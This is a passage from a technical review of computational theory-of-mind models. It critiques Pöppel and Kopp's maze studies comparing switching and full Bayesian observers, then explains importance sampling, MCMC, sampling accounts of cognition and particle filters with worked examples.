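The conditions had a large effect on behaviour. With no uncertainty, over 83 per cent of trajectories were at most 20 per cent longer than the shortest route. The figure was about 32 per cent with path uncertainty and under 8 per cent with destination uncertainty, where most people had to go from exit to exit. The layout of the maze also mattered for people who could not see the walls. They took only 14 per cent more steps than necessary in one variant of the fifth maze, because walking straight at the exit is close to the best route there, but 163 per cent more in one variant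 of the third maze.

### The full model and three specialised models

The full model allows the desired exit and the person's beliefs about the colours and the walls to vary. Each specialised model fixes one or both of those beliefs.

| Model | Assumption about the person | Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Full | none of those below | 192 |
| True-world | knows the walls | 96 |
| True-goal | knows the colours but not the walls | 4 |
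| True-world-and-goal (the simplest) | knows the walls and the colours | 4 |

The true-goal model has only four hypotheses because it always uses the freespace assumption, that the person treats unseen cells as passable. The full model also includes the possibility that the person knows the maze. Each specialised model matches one of the three conditions. All the models include four possible exits, even for participants who saw only one.

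The models use the Boltzmann rule with β = 1.5, and each remaining step lowers a move's value by one. Suppose the exit lies diagonally across an open floor, so that two of the four possible moves bring the person closer and two take them further away. A move away from the exit leaves two more steps than a move towards it, so it is e³, or about 20, times less probable. Each move towards the exit therefore has a probability of 0.48, and each move away has a probability of 0.02.

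### How the switching model works

The switching model chooses among the three specialised models and never runs the full one. The procedure has four steps.

1. Start with the simplest model, which assumes that the person knows everything the observer knows.
2. After each move, calculate how surprising it was under the current model and add this to a running total.
3. If the total exceeds a threshold, initially 20 nats, run all three specialised models on the whole trajectory so far. Continue with the one that has the lowest total surprise, which may be the one already in use.
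4. Raise the threshold by 50 per cent, to 30, then 45, then 67.5, so that erratic behaviour does not cause a re-evaluation at every step.

On the open floor, a right move adds 0.74 nats and a wrong one adds 3.74. Someone who makes no mistakes will still exceed the threshold of 20 nats after 27 moves, because the model assigns the same probability to two equally good moves. Crossing the threshold therefore depends partly on how far the person has walked. Pöppel and Kopp found that re-evaluations were more frequent in the mazes with the longest routes.

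They tried a second measure of surprise, log(1 + P_max − P(a)), which does not penalize a choice between equally good moves. Here P(a) is the probability the model gave to the actual move, and P_max is the highest probability it gave to any move. The measure is seriously flawed as a test of accuracy, because a model that gives every move the same probability always scores zero, a perfect score, although it predicts nothing.

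Pöppel and Kopp based the first threshold on the average surprise in part of the no-uncertainty data and chose β by testing the models on samples from all three conditions. They therefore tuned both settings on some of the data used in the comparison, although they report that the results were stable over a range of thresholds.

### Which model predicted best

The table gives the mean surprise per trajectory in nats, with standard deviations in brackets. Lower is better.

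| Model | All trajectories | No uncertainty | Destination uncertainty | Path uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 43.70 (41.98) | 29.14 | 48.89 | 53.14 |
| True-world | 49.03 (44.56) | 32.96 | 50.88 | 63.28 |
| True-goal | 45.61 (51.67) | 22.87 | 72.06 | 42.25 |
| True-world-and-goal | 47.81 (59.76) | 13.83 | 75.39 | 54.58 |
| Switching | 34.19 (46.29) | 13.08 | 48.80 | 40.86 |

The simplest model and the true-goal model each beat the full model by more than 10 nats in the condition they were designed for. The true-world model did slightly worse than the full model in its own condition. All three specialised models did worse than the full model overall, because each was also used to predict people whose knowledge it described wrongly. The switching model had the lowest mean in every condition.

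The standard deviations are about as large as the means. Surprise adds up over a trajectory, so longer walks have higher totals, and some participants moved in ways that no model of a rational agent could explain. A few very poorly predicted trajectories can therefore raise a mean a lot. The simplest model predicted 61 per cent of trajectories better than the full model did, but its mean surprise was 4 nats higher because it predicted very badly when its assumption was wrong.

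Comparing the models trajectory by trajectory avoids part of this problem. The switching model scored at least as well as the full model on 85 per cent of trajectories. Pöppel and Kopp (2018) tested this advantage with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the paired differences. The p-value was below 0.005 with no uncertainty and with path uncertainty, and just under 0.006 with destination uncertainty. Most participants contributed six trajectories, so the 687 trajectories provide less evidence than 687 independent ones would.

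With the second measure of surprise, the switching model still beat the full model on 73 per cent of trajectories. But the full model now beat the simplest model on 55 per cent, up from 39 per cent. One would expect this from a measure that penalises vague predictions only lightly.

### Credit in hindsight

The switching model's scores overstate how well it predicted. Pöppel and Kopp mention that its surprise is the same as that of the specialised model it ends up using, so when it switches, the new model's score for the earlier moves replaces the surprise that had built up.

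Suppose the simplest model accumulates 21 nats over the first 25 moves. The switching model then re-evaluates those moves under the true-world model, which would have accumulated only 15 nats, and switches to it. The remaining moves add 18 nats. An observer using this procedure live would have accumulated 21 + 18 = 39 nats, but the reported score would be 15 + 18 = 33. The reported score leaves out 6 nats from moves that the observer had already predicted badly.

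The published comparisons count a tie as a win for both models, so their percentages add up to more than 100 whenever there are ties. For example, the switching model did at least as well as the true-world model on 99.1 per cent of trajectories, and the true-world model did at least as well as the switching model on 33.2 per cent. These add up to 132.3 per cent, so the two models must have tied on 32.3 per cent of trajectories. The same calculation for each specialised model gives the following percentages.

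| Trajectories and measure | Tied with simplest | Tied with true-world | Tied with true-goal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, surprise in nats | 46.4 | 32.3 | 22.0 | 100.7 |
| All, second measure | 36.7 | 38.1 | 25.2 | 100.0 |
| Destination uncertainty, surprise in nats | 11.5 | 83.3 | 5.7 | 100.4 |

Two of the rows add up to slightly more than 100, and the excess matches the share of trajectories on which the simplest and true-goal models tied. The switching model's score therefore always equalled some specialised model's score for the entire trajectory. With destination uncertainty, it tied with the true-world model on 83 per cent of trajectories, even though it always started with a different model.

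How much this matters depends on the condition. With destination uncertainty, the switching model led the full model by less than 0.1 nats and switched in nearly nine out of ten trajectories, so counting all the surprise it accumulated would almost certainly make it worse than the full model. With no uncertainty, it averaged only 0.29 re-evaluations per trajectory. If each one left out 20 nats or slightly more, its mean surprise would rise by 6 or 7 nats to about 20, still well below the full model's 29.14. With path uncertainty, either model could be better after this correction, but the true-goal model alone beat the full model by 11 nats without any switching.

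*Data and Analysis for: Satisficing Models of Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Pöppel, 2018) contains the trajectories and analysis scripts, so other researchers can recalculate the scores with a running total.

With destination uncertainty, the switching model ended up using a model that assumes the person knows the colours on about 17 per cent of trajectories, although none of these participants knew them at the start. Pöppel and Kopp explain that some people took an efficient route by luck, or because the maze left them little choice. A model with a false assumption can then predict their moves best. They scored predicted moves because they think good predictions in these mazes require a fairly accurate account of the person's mental state, but these trajectories are exceptions.

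### Combining the simple models without hindsight

An observer can get nearly the same accuracy from the specialised models without choosing the best one in hindsight, by running all three and averaging their predictions, with more weight on the models that have predicted better so far. Koolen and de Rooij (2008) state in *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* that this kind of Bayesian average gives the whole sequence of observations a probability at least as high as the best model's probability multiplied by that model's initial weight. With three equally weighted models, the average's total log loss can therefore exceed the best model's by at most ln 3, or 1.10, nats.

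This guarantee holds for every trajectory. The switching model's reported score always belongs to one of the three specialised models, so the best of the three scores at least as well. The average's mean surprise would therefore be at most 34.19 + 1.10, or about 35.3 nats, compared with the full model's 43.70. In the 2019 timings, running all three models takes about 4.1 milliseconds per move. The study therefore still supports simple models when they are scored fairly, although with destination uncertainty the limit is 49.9 nats, slightly worse than the full model's 48.89.

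The switching rule can also switch too late. Pöppel and Kopp describe a participant who inspected all four exits. At the 34th move, she saw the colour of one exit and turned away from it, which makes little sense for someone who already knew the colours. The surprise of the two models that assume such knowledge rose quickly. But these two models had predicted the early moves better, so the true-world model's total surprise remained higher than theirs until the 64th move, and the switching model did not adopt it before then.

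van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, call this the catch-up phenomenon. Their example uses two models that predict the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. One predicts from the previous character, the other from the previous two. The first is better for roughly 100,000 characters, while the second still has too little data, and it builds up a lead of about 40,000 bits. The second is better from then on, but a Bayesian average does not start to behave like it until about character 310,000, when it has made up the whole deficit.

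Their solution, the switch distribution, assigns prior probabilities to sequences of models, such as "the first model until character 100,000, then the second", whereas the Bayesian average assigns them only to single models. It can therefore adapt soon after the best model changes, and can score better than any single model. Van Erven and colleagues' algorithm runs in time proportional to the number of models times the number of observations. In the mazes, the switch distribution would suit modelling a person who doesn't know the colours at first and learns them on the way.

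*Adaptive and Satisficing Cognition for Theory of Mind in Interaction* (Pöppel and Kopp, 2021) calls its own switching strategy "rather simplistic". *Models for Satisficing Mentalizing* (Pöppel, 2023) tests further strategies.

### Why the full model predicted so poorly

Pöppel and Kopp attribute the full model's weak results to excessive flexibility. The model spreads its probability over so many combinations of desire and belief that almost any move seems about equally likely. Flexibility does weaken a Bayesian model's results, but the guarantee for averages limits how much, and the full model did far worse than that limit allows.

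The 192 hypotheses include the four that make up the simplest model. If all 192 start out equally probable, those four have 1/48 of the probability. An exact Bayesian calculation over the 192 can therefore do at most ln 48, or 3.87, nats worse than the simplest model on any trajectory. With no uncertainty, its mean would be at most 17.7 nats. The full model's mean was 29.14 nats, 15.3 nats worse than the simplest model's.

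The excess must come from how the full model updates its probabilities. It keeps separate probabilities for the exit the person wants, the colours and the walls, and multiplies them together. It also updates the colour probabilities only when an exit comes into the person's view, and the person's moves don't otherwise affect them.

A person who knows the maze might walk straight towards the exit in the top left corner. Until an exit comes into view, the full model gives all 24 colour arrangements equal probability, so whichever colour the person wants is equally likely to be in any of the four places. The walk therefore provides no evidence about the desired colour or the colour arrangement. After 20 steps towards the corner, the full model still gives each of the four places the same probability of being the destination. An exact calculation would raise the joint probability of every pairing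 of desired colour and arrangement that puts that colour in the top left corner, and would predict the next step accordingly.

The true-world model updates its colour probabilities in the same way and has the same weakness. Pöppel and Kopp examined a trajectory with path uncertainty in which neither model could infer anything about the desired exit until about step 68, when the person saw the final exit and walked towards it.

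A companion study, *Egocentric Tendencies in Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Pöppel and Kopp, 2019), compared similar models with human observers. The analysis included 167 people, who watched four recorded trajectories and could see the colour of every exit. At 22 points, they had to name the player's desired destination or say that they did not know. One group first had to say whether they thought the player knew the colours.

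The answers of the group that got no such question correlated at only 0.40 with a model that assumes the player does not know the colours at first. On two of the four recordings, that model gave every destination the same probability throughout. The correlation was 0.85 for a model that assumes the player knows the colours, and highest, at 0.94, for a crude sampling model. The sampling model keeps one guess at a time and is more likely to discard it when the player's moves fit it badly. Pöppel and Kopp fitted the parameters of all three models to maximize these correlations.

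They conclude that people often attribute their own knowledge to others and favour whichever exit is closest. Other results from the study support this. Even after a player had turned away from an exit in plain view, the share of observers who said the player did not know the colours never exceeded 55 per cent. The low correlation of 0.40 is weaker evidence that people depart from optimal inference. An ideal observer would be unsure whether the player knew the colours, and could learn something about that from the route.

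The limit of 17.7 nats applies only to people with no uncertainty. Under destination uncertainty, people revise their beliefs whenever they see an exit, so the simplest model is a poor benchmark. The maze study therefore shows that simple models can outperform this particular full model, but not how they would compare with exact inference over the same hypotheses.

### Where the time goes

The study's timings look like strong evidence for simple models. The full model took 28 times as long as the simplest model in the 2019 paper and 553 times as long in the 2018 paper. The 2018 paper gives an absolute time only for the simplest model, but the other times can be calculated from the ratios.

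| Model | Hypotheses | Mean time in 2018 (ms) | Mean time in 2019 (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 192 | 42.2 | 33.22 |
| True-world | 96 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| True-goal | 4 | 1.85 | 1.37 |
| True-world-and-goal | 4 | 0.08 | 1.20 |
| Switching | 4 or 96 at a time | 2.02 | 2.60 |

Pöppel and Kopp write that the full model's complexity "rises exponentially, even in our simple discrete 2D domain". The number of hypotheses does rise exponentially, but these measurements cannot show that running time does, because that would require timing a series of models with more and more variables or exits, and every maze had four exits. The full model took 24 times as long as the true-goal model in 2019 and 23 times as long in 2018, which looks like a single multiplication by the 24 possible colour arrangements.

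Computing time did not rise in proportion to the number of hypotheses in this study. The true-world model has 24 times as many hypotheses as the simplest model, but took only 25 per cent longer in 2019, because both need the same walking distances to the same four places. Once a program has calculated those distances, evaluating another hypothesis takes only about 0.003 milliseconds.

Stored distances probably also explain why the gap between the full and simplest models shrank from 553-fold in 2018 to 28-fold in 2019. The full model became only slightly faster, while the simplest became about 16 times slower. In 2019, the researchers cleared the stored distances after each trajectory to make the comparison fairer. Models that use true distances can easily reuse them, but distances under the freespace assumption are harder to reuse because they depend on which walls the person has seen. The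 simplest model and the true-world model each took about 1.1 milliseconds longer than in 2018, which is consistent with both having to recalculate the same distances for every trajectory. The 2018 ratio therefore seems to reflect mainly how much earlier work the simplest model could reuse.

The full model could also reuse distances, even within a single move, because its 192 hypotheses need only eight sets of them. The close match with 24 suggests that the program instead recalculated the freespace distances for each colour arrangement.

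Judging from the published times, reuse would cut the full model's time to roughly 3.2 milliseconds, about a tenth of its measured time and not much more than the switching model's 2.60. The simplest and true-goal models together take 2.57 milliseconds, which covers both kinds of distance to all four places. The other 184 hypotheses, at 0.003 milliseconds each, would add about 0.6 milliseconds.

Even with reused distances, the number of hypotheses would still grow with the number of exits. Eight exits would give 40,320 colour arrangements and 645,120 hypotheses. At the same rate, going through them all would take about two seconds per move, while participants took about 0.59 seconds to make one. With four exits, even the slow version of the full model took about 0.04 seconds per move, so it could easily keep up with participants.

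The switching model takes 2.60 milliseconds on average, but it pauses for longer when it re-evaluates, because it runs three models on the entire path so far. At the 60th move, this could take about a quarter of a second. Running all three models continuously takes longer on average but spreads the computation evenly over the moves.

### Approximation as another route

Pöppel and Kopp chose mazes small enough for their models to sum over every hypothesis, so that approximation errors would not influence the comparison. Another reason they left out sampling, which they gave in 2018, was that it works on simple models as well as complex ones.

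In the 2019 paper, Pöppel and Kopp describe approximate inference as an alternative to switching. They accept that it can counter the exponential growth of the full model, but say it has its own trade-off between accuracy and speed. They expect approximation to speed up the simpler models too, though not necessarily by the same factor.

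## Estimating the answer from samples: how accuracy depends on their number

Monte Carlo estimation replaces a sum over every hypothesis with a count over a random sample. An observer who could draw hypotheses at random from the posterior would estimate the probability that the colleague wants coffee as the share of draws in which she wants coffee. If the true probability is p and the n draws are independent, the typical size of the error, called the standard error, is:

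standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.05 for 100 draws and 0.005 for 10,000, so each extra decimal place of accuracy takes 100 times as many draws. The formula does not include the number of hypotheses, so 100 draws are as accurate for a model with a billion hypotheses as for one with four.

The formula gives the absolute error, which can be large relative to a small probability. If an explanation has a posterior probability of 0.001, there is a 37 per cent chance that it will not appear in any of 1,000 draws.

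### Why draws from the posterior are hard to get

The most obvious way to sample from a posterior, listing the probability of every hypothesis and picking one in proportion to its probability, requires the observer to have the exact answer already.

Rejection sampling doesn't require a list of all the hypotheses. The observer draws a hypothesis from the prior, simulates what a person with those desires and beliefs would do, and keeps the hypothesis only if the simulated actions match the observed ones. The hypotheses kept are exact draws from the posterior. In the coffee example, 30 per cent are kept, because Z is 0.3. When the observed behaviour is longer, almost none are. On the open floor in Pöppel and Kopp's mazes, even the correct hypothesis gives each good move a probability of only 0.48, so a simulated walk would match 20 observed moves about four times in ten million.

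Gershman and Beck (2017), in *Complex Probabilistic Inference*, describe the two most widely used alternatives, importance sampling and Markov chain Monte Carlo.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from an easier distribution and then corrects for the difference.

1. Draw n hypotheses from a proposal distribution q.
2. Give each drawn hypothesis h the weight P(a | h) × P(h) / q(h).
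3. Divide every weight by the sum of the weights.
4. To estimate the probability of a statement, add up the weights of the draws in which it is true.

If the proposal is the prior, P(h) and q(h) cancel and the weight is simply the likelihood.

Suppose an observer makes eight draws from the prior in the coffee example, and two of them are the leading hypothesis, that the person being observed wants coffee and believes it is in the kitchen. Those two draws each have a weight of 0.9 and the other six each have a weight of 0.1, so the hypothesis's estimated probability is 1.8 / 2.4 = 0.75. If three of the eight draws were the leading hypothesis, the estimate would be 0.84, and if only one were, it would be 0.56. About one time in ten, none of the eight draws is the leading hypothesis, so its estimated probability is zero.

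Unequal weights also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The effective sample size, a common measure of this, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the eight draws with two hits, it is 3.4. Gershman and Beck use the term degeneracy for the case where the proposal concentrates on hypotheses with low posterior probability and the few draws that land elsewhere carry nearly all the weight.

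### How many draws importance sampling needs

The number of draws depends on how far the posterior is from the proposal. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this distance:

D = Σ P(h | a) × ln(P(h | a) / q(h)), over all hypotheses h

The Kullback-Leibler divergence D of the posterior from the proposal is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as the posterior concentrates on hypotheses that the proposal rarely produces. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, in a fairly general setting, about exp(D) draws are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) also derives lower bounds on the number of draws, and gives examples of quantities that smaller samples will probably estimate badly.

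If N hypotheses are equally likely under the prior and the posterior probability is all on one of them, D is ln N, so exp(D) is N. Importance sampling from the prior then needs about as many draws as there are hypotheses, which makes it no more efficient than enumeration.

More behaviour makes this worse, because it concentrates the posterior. After the colleague's first walk to the kitchen, exp(D) is 1.7. If her desire and belief stay fixed, a second identical walk raises it to 3.3 and a third to 3.9, close to the maximum of 4. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) studies this effect with a related measure, the chi-squared divergence. The posterior moves away from the prior as observations become less noisy, as the prior becomes more uncertain, and as the number of variables grows.

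The rule holds only if the logarithm of the ratio between posterior and proposal stays close to its average for most draws from the posterior. It fails, for example, when the posterior gives one of 192 hypotheses half the probability and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 191. Here exp(D) is about 7, but seven draws from a uniform prior have less than a 4 per cent chance of including the leading hypothesis. Until it is drawn, all the weights are equal and the estimate looks sound.

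An observer cannot calculate D beforehand because it depends on the posterior. A common substitute is to estimate the variance of the answer from the weights and stop sampling when it is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that this check is unreliable. In one of their examples, the proposal is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is the number for a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The estimated error stayed fairly small from one draw to a million, whether or not the answer was accurate. They suggest checking the heaviest draw's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated runs, and trusting the estimate only if that share is below a threshold such as 0.01. They note that this check also fails when one hypothesis has half the posterior probability.

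### Sampling from 192 hypotheses

Pöppel and Kopp's full maze model has 192 hypotheses. Suppose they are equally probable at first and the person's behaviour then rules out all but one. The probability that n draws from the prior all miss the true hypothesis is (191/192)ⁿ. An observer who samples from the prior therefore needs 574 draws for a 95 per cent chance of considering the true hypothesis, about three times the 192 evaluations that enumeration requires. With 192 draws, the chance is 63 per cent.

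Many of the 574 draws are repeats, so a program that stored its results would evaluate only about 182 different hypotheses, but that is still nearly the whole list. Drawing without repeats does not help either, because reaching a 95 per cent chance still takes 183 draws.

In this case a single draw of the true hypothesis is enough to get the posterior right, because that hypothesis then receives all the weight. An observer needs Z to work out how surprising the behaviour was and to compare models. Estimating Z with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value would take far more draws, about 19,100.

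### When sampling saves work

Sampling does much better when many hypotheses explain the behaviour equally well. If the person walks across an open floor to the top left exit, the walk fits every hypothesis in which they believe the colour they want is in that corner. There are 48 of these, because the person could want any of four colours, could have any of six beliefs about the other three exits, and may or may not know the walls.

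| Hypotheses that fit the behaviour equally well, out of 192 | exp(D) | Prior draws for a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 574 |
| 24 | 8 | 23 |
| 48 | 4 | 11 |

Eleven draws are also enough to tell where the person is going, because all 48 hypotheses predict the same destination. In a maze this small, an exact method does just as well by reusing the eight sets of distances. But the number of draws needed depends on the fraction of hypotheses that fit, not on their total number. With eight exits there are 645,120 hypotheses, but one in eight still puts the desired colour in the top left corner, so the observer needs 23 draws to find one that does. About 800 draws would include 100 that fit, enough to estimate a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.05.

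A good proposal can help even if only one hypothesis fits. Suppose the observer takes half of the draws from the 48 hypotheses in which the person is heading for the exit that their first steps point towards, and the other half from the prior. The number of draws needed for a 95 per cent chance of including the true hypothesis falls from 574 to 229 if the person is heading for that exit, but rises to 1,149 if not. The observer should keep some draws from the prior because a hypothesis that the proposal never produces will have an estimated probability of zero, however many draws there are.

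### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) moves from one hypothesis to another in small random steps and records how often it visits each, so it does not need a proposal that resembles the whole posterior. The most common version, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, is simple when each proposed change is as probable as its reverse.

1. Start with any hypothesis h.
2. Propose a small change, such as a different desire with the same belief. Call the result h′.
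3. Calculate r, the likelihood times prior for h′ divided by the likelihood times prior for h.
4. If r is at least 1, move to h′. Otherwise, move with probability r, or stay and count h again.
5. Repeat from step 2. The estimated probability of a statement is the share of steps at which it was true.

The chain never needs Z, because Z would divide both halves of the ratio and cancel out.

In the coffee example, a chain could pick either the desire or the belief at random and propose its other value. At the leading hypothesis, either change gives r = 0.025 / 0.225, or 1/9, so the chain accepts one such proposal in nine. From either neighbouring hypothesis, it always accepts a proposal to move back. Over a long run, 75 per cent of its steps are at the leading hypothesis, which matches that hypothesis's exact posterior probability.

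Each step starts from the last and often repeats it, so the steps are not independent draws. For estimating the probability of the leading hypothesis, four steps of this chain give about as much information as one independent draw. The early steps also depend on the arbitrary starting point. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Noise in Cognition* that users commonly discard these early steps, and that the visits match the posterior exactly only as the number of steps approaches infinity.

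The chain must also compute a likelihood for each new hypothesis it considers, which often requires another round of planning. If a chain stored no results, 192 steps through the maze model would take about as much computation as evaluating all 192 hypotheses.

MCMC works worst when good explanations lie far apart, with only bad ones between them. Mentalizing easily produces this pattern because a change in desire can compensate for a change in belief. Suppose a colleague believes either that the kitchen has coffee and another room has tea, or the reverse, and the observer does not know which. She takes five steps towards the kitchen, each with a probability of 0.9 if she thinks the drink she wants is there and 0.1 if she does not. She may want coffee and think the coffee is in the kitchen, or want tea and think the tea is there. With equal priors, each of these two explanations has a posterior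 probability of almost exactly 0.5.

A chain that changes one variable at a time must first pass through a hypothesis in which she is walking away from the drink she wants. It accepts such a move one time in 9 after one step of behaviour, but only one time in 59,049 (9⁵) after five. A run of a few thousand iterations will probably stay with the first explanation it reaches and assign a probability near 1 to that account of what she wants. Gibbs sampling, a version of MCMC that redraws one variable at a time given the current values of the others, gets stuck in the same way.

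If the modeller anticipates the problem, the chain can propose changing desire and belief together, and it will accept every such swap. A more general remedy is to run several chains at once. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater do this in *Mental Sampling in Multimodal Representations*, where some of the chains are "heated", meaning that they sample from a flattened version of the distribution. At a temperature of 5, which raises each probability to the power of 1/5, a chain would again accept the bad intermediate hypothesis one time in 9. The chains sometimes exchange positions, so the unheated chain can reach the other explanation without passing through the intermediate hypothesis itself, though the extra chains require more likelihood calculations.

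### How many samples a decision needs

Choosing between two actions usually requires less accuracy than estimating a probability. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, calculated how often someone would choose correctly by drawing k hypotheses from the posterior and taking the action that most of them favour. If the better action is correct with probability p, and a majority of the draws favours it with probability q, the chance of a correct choice is:

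q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

Suppose the posterior is 0.7 for coffee and 0.3 for tea, and the observer wants to hand the colleague the right drink. Someone who knows the exact posterior always chooses coffee and is right 70 per cent of the time. An observer who relies on one draw chooses coffee 70 per cent of the time and tea otherwise, and so is right 58 per cent of the time. Going with the majority of three draws raises this to about 61 per cent, and the majority of eleven to 67 per cent.

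The first draw provides most of the improvement in accuracy. If every value of p is equally likely, guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, one draw 67 per cent, three draws 70 per cent and the exact posterior 75 per cent. Vul and colleagues then took into account the time each draw takes. Suppose an action takes one second, each draw takes a fifth of a second, and the person gains a point for a correct choice and loses one for a mistake. The person gains an average of 0.28 points per second with one draw per decision and 0.25 with three, because the extra accuracy does not make up for the lost time. Vul and colleagues found that one draw was best whenever an action took less than about ten times as long as a draw.

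People seem to use more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues reanalysed 25 studies in which people predicted which of two outcomes would occur. The number of samples implied by people's choices rose with how much the better strategy was worth, with a correlation of 0.61.

A sample in this analysis is an exact, independent draw from the posterior. Vul and colleagues acknowledge that producing one may take many MCMC steps and is probably slow. In the case where one of 192 hypotheses is true, an observer who starts from the prior may have to evaluate hundreds of hypotheses to get one good draw. Their result therefore limits how many draws are worth having but does not reduce the computation each draw requires.

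A few samples are also a poor basis for decisions where an unlikely outcome would be disastrous. In Russian roulette, an example Vul and colleagues use, the chamber is empty with probability 5/6, so three independent draws will all be harmless 58 per cent of the time. They suggest giving extra weight to possibilities whose outcomes vary widely, so that high-stakes ones are sampled more often than their probability alone would warrant. Their argument for using few samples also concerns choices rather than graded judgements. If someone has to say how likely it is that a colleague wants coffee, one draw can only give an answer of 0 or 1. Vul and colleagues note that people seem to use more samples, or the whole distribution, for graded judgements like this. Baker and colleagues asked for such judgements in their maze experiments.

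### Whether people sample

Sampling could explain why the average of many people's answers often matches a Bayesian model although the individual answers do not. Vul and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people learned to sort objects into two categories. The proportion who put a new object in each category was close to the exact Bayesian probability. But each person's answers suggested that they had used only one or a few sorting rules, and more people seemed to use the more probable rules.

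Sanborn and Chater (2017), in *The sampling brain*, defend their 2016 proposal that the brain draws samples instead of calculating with probabilities. They argue that this produces well-known errors if the sampler explores only one of several separate peaks in the probability distribution. One is the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone. Another is the unpacking effect, in which listing examples in a question changes the answer. Someone might think a colleague more likely to have gone to the kitchen "to wash a cup, get some milk or for some other reason" than for "a reason other than coffee", because the examples start the search near good explanations. Unlikely examples lower people's estimates, according to the review in *The samplr package*.

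Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, add that people correct for having few samples. Two hits in two draws do not justify certainty, so people move the observed share towards the middle. If N is the number of samples and α is the strength of the correction, the average estimate for an event with probability P is:

(N × P + α) / (N + 2α)

With eight samples and α = 1, someone judging the four hypotheses in the coffee example one at a time would on average give the leading hypothesis a probability of 0.70 instead of 0.75, and each of the others 0.17 instead of 0.083. The four estimates add up to 1.2 instead of 1. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* derives the general result that this excess grows with the number of alternatives and disappears when there are only two. People's judgements show both patterns.

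The variation in people's answers also suggests that they estimate from samples. In experiments described by Sanborn and colleagues, people estimated the same probabilities several times. Their answers varied most when the probability was near one half and less towards 0 and 1, as the formula for the standard error predicts. Random noise of a constant size would not produce this pattern. When people tried to tap out the same three-second interval 1,000 times, each error depended on many earlier ones and occasional jumps were very large. MCMC with several coupled chains produces both features, whereas independent draws would produce neither.

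Other mechanisms could produce many of the same results. An older model assumes that people follow probability theory but make random errors when they count remembered events. It predicts the same average judgements as the Bayesian sampler for single events and combinations of events. In two experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that the Bayesian sampler, their own model, fitted average judgements better, including those of conditional probabilities, where the two models differ. Which model better fitted the spread of individual answers depended on the assumed number of samples.

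Alday, Schlesewsky and Bornkessel-Schlesewsky, in *Commentary on Sanborn and Chater*, connect the sampling proposal to Karl Friston's theory that the brain minimizes a quantity called free energy by fitting a simple distribution, such as a single bell curve, to the true posterior. Sanborn and Chater replied that fitting a single curve to a posterior with several peaks might lead to the same fallacies, and so offer a competing explanation of them. Sanborn (2015), in *Types of approximation for probabilistic cognition*, suggests that sampling more easily explains variable answers, while fitted distributions more easily explain stable biases. Gershman and Beck caution that even variable answers can come from a deterministic but flawed calculation, and that researchers have rarely tested the two kinds of approximation against each other.

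Most of this evidence comes from judgements about quantities, durations and chances, not about other people's minds. An exception is Pöppel and Kopp's study, in which people watched maze players. The observers' answers best matched the crude model that samples one guess at a time, though a model without any sampling came fairly close.

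## Particle filters that infer goals while a plan unfolds

The samplers described so far work on finished behaviour. Someone watching a colleague cross the office sees one movement at a time, and would have to start sampling again after each one. A particle filter avoids this by updating a set of weighted hypotheses, called particles, whenever a new action arrives. Each update has up to four steps.

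1. Extend: work out what each particle predicts next. This may mean drawing a change of mind at random or planning a few more moves.
2. Weight: multiply each particle's weight by the probability it gave to the observed action.
3. Resample: if a few particles hold most of the weight, draw a new set of the same size from the old one, with replacement and in proportion to weight. Then make all the weights equal.
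4. Rejuvenate (optional): propose a random change to each particle, and accept or reject it by the Metropolis–Hastings rule.

As in importance sampling, the estimated probability of a goal is its share of the total weight.

### How a filter loses the right answer

Resampling is necessary because without it a few particles end up with almost all the weight. If half of the particles predict each action well, only about one in a thousand will have predicted ten actions in a row. The others still take up computation but contribute almost nothing. When mental states can change from step to step, each particle represents one of a rapidly growing number of possible histories, and *State Estimation* (2026) notes that the number of particles a filter needs without resampling grows exponentially with the number of steps.

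Resampling concentrates the particles on hypotheses with high weight, but it can delete hypotheses that later turn out to be true. Suppose a filter starts the coffee example with eight particles, two for each hypothesis, and the colleague takes one step towards the kitchen.

| Wants | Believes the coffee is in the | Share of weight after the step | Expected copies after resampling | Chance of no copies |
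|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | kitchen | 0.75 | 6 | almost 0 |
| coffee | lounge | 0.083 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| tea | kitchen | 0.083 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| tea | lounge | 0.083 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The shares in the third column are exact, but resampling loses at least one hypothesis in 90 per cent of runs and both tea hypotheses in 23 per cent. If the colleague then turns round and takes three steps towards the lounge, the exact posterior gives tea a probability of 0.66. A filter that has lost both tea hypotheses gives it zero, and no later action can change that, because reweighting cannot restore a missing particle.

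Using more particles makes such losses rarer, and so does a better way of drawing them. *A review of sequential Monte Carlo methods for real-time disease modeling* (2024) reports that alternatives to the simple draw in the table generally work better. One of them, residual resampling, rounds each particle's expected number of copies down to a whole number, makes that many copies, and fills only the remaining places at random. In the example, the leading hypothesis would get exactly six copies, and the chance of losing both tea hypotheses would fall from 23 to 11 per cent.

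Filters also avoid unnecessary resampling, usually by resampling only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. *Fighting Sample Degeneracy and Impoverishment in Particle Filters* (2013) gives half the number of particles as a threshold. The eight particles above have an effective sample size of 3.4, so a filter would resample with that threshold, which is 4, but not with a threshold of a quarter, which is 2.

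Resampling also reduces the number of distinct histories among the particles. Surviving particles often descend from the same ancestor and share its early history, a problem that *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) calls path degeneracy. A filter may therefore estimate well what the colleague wants now but keep only one hypothesis about what she believed when she set off.

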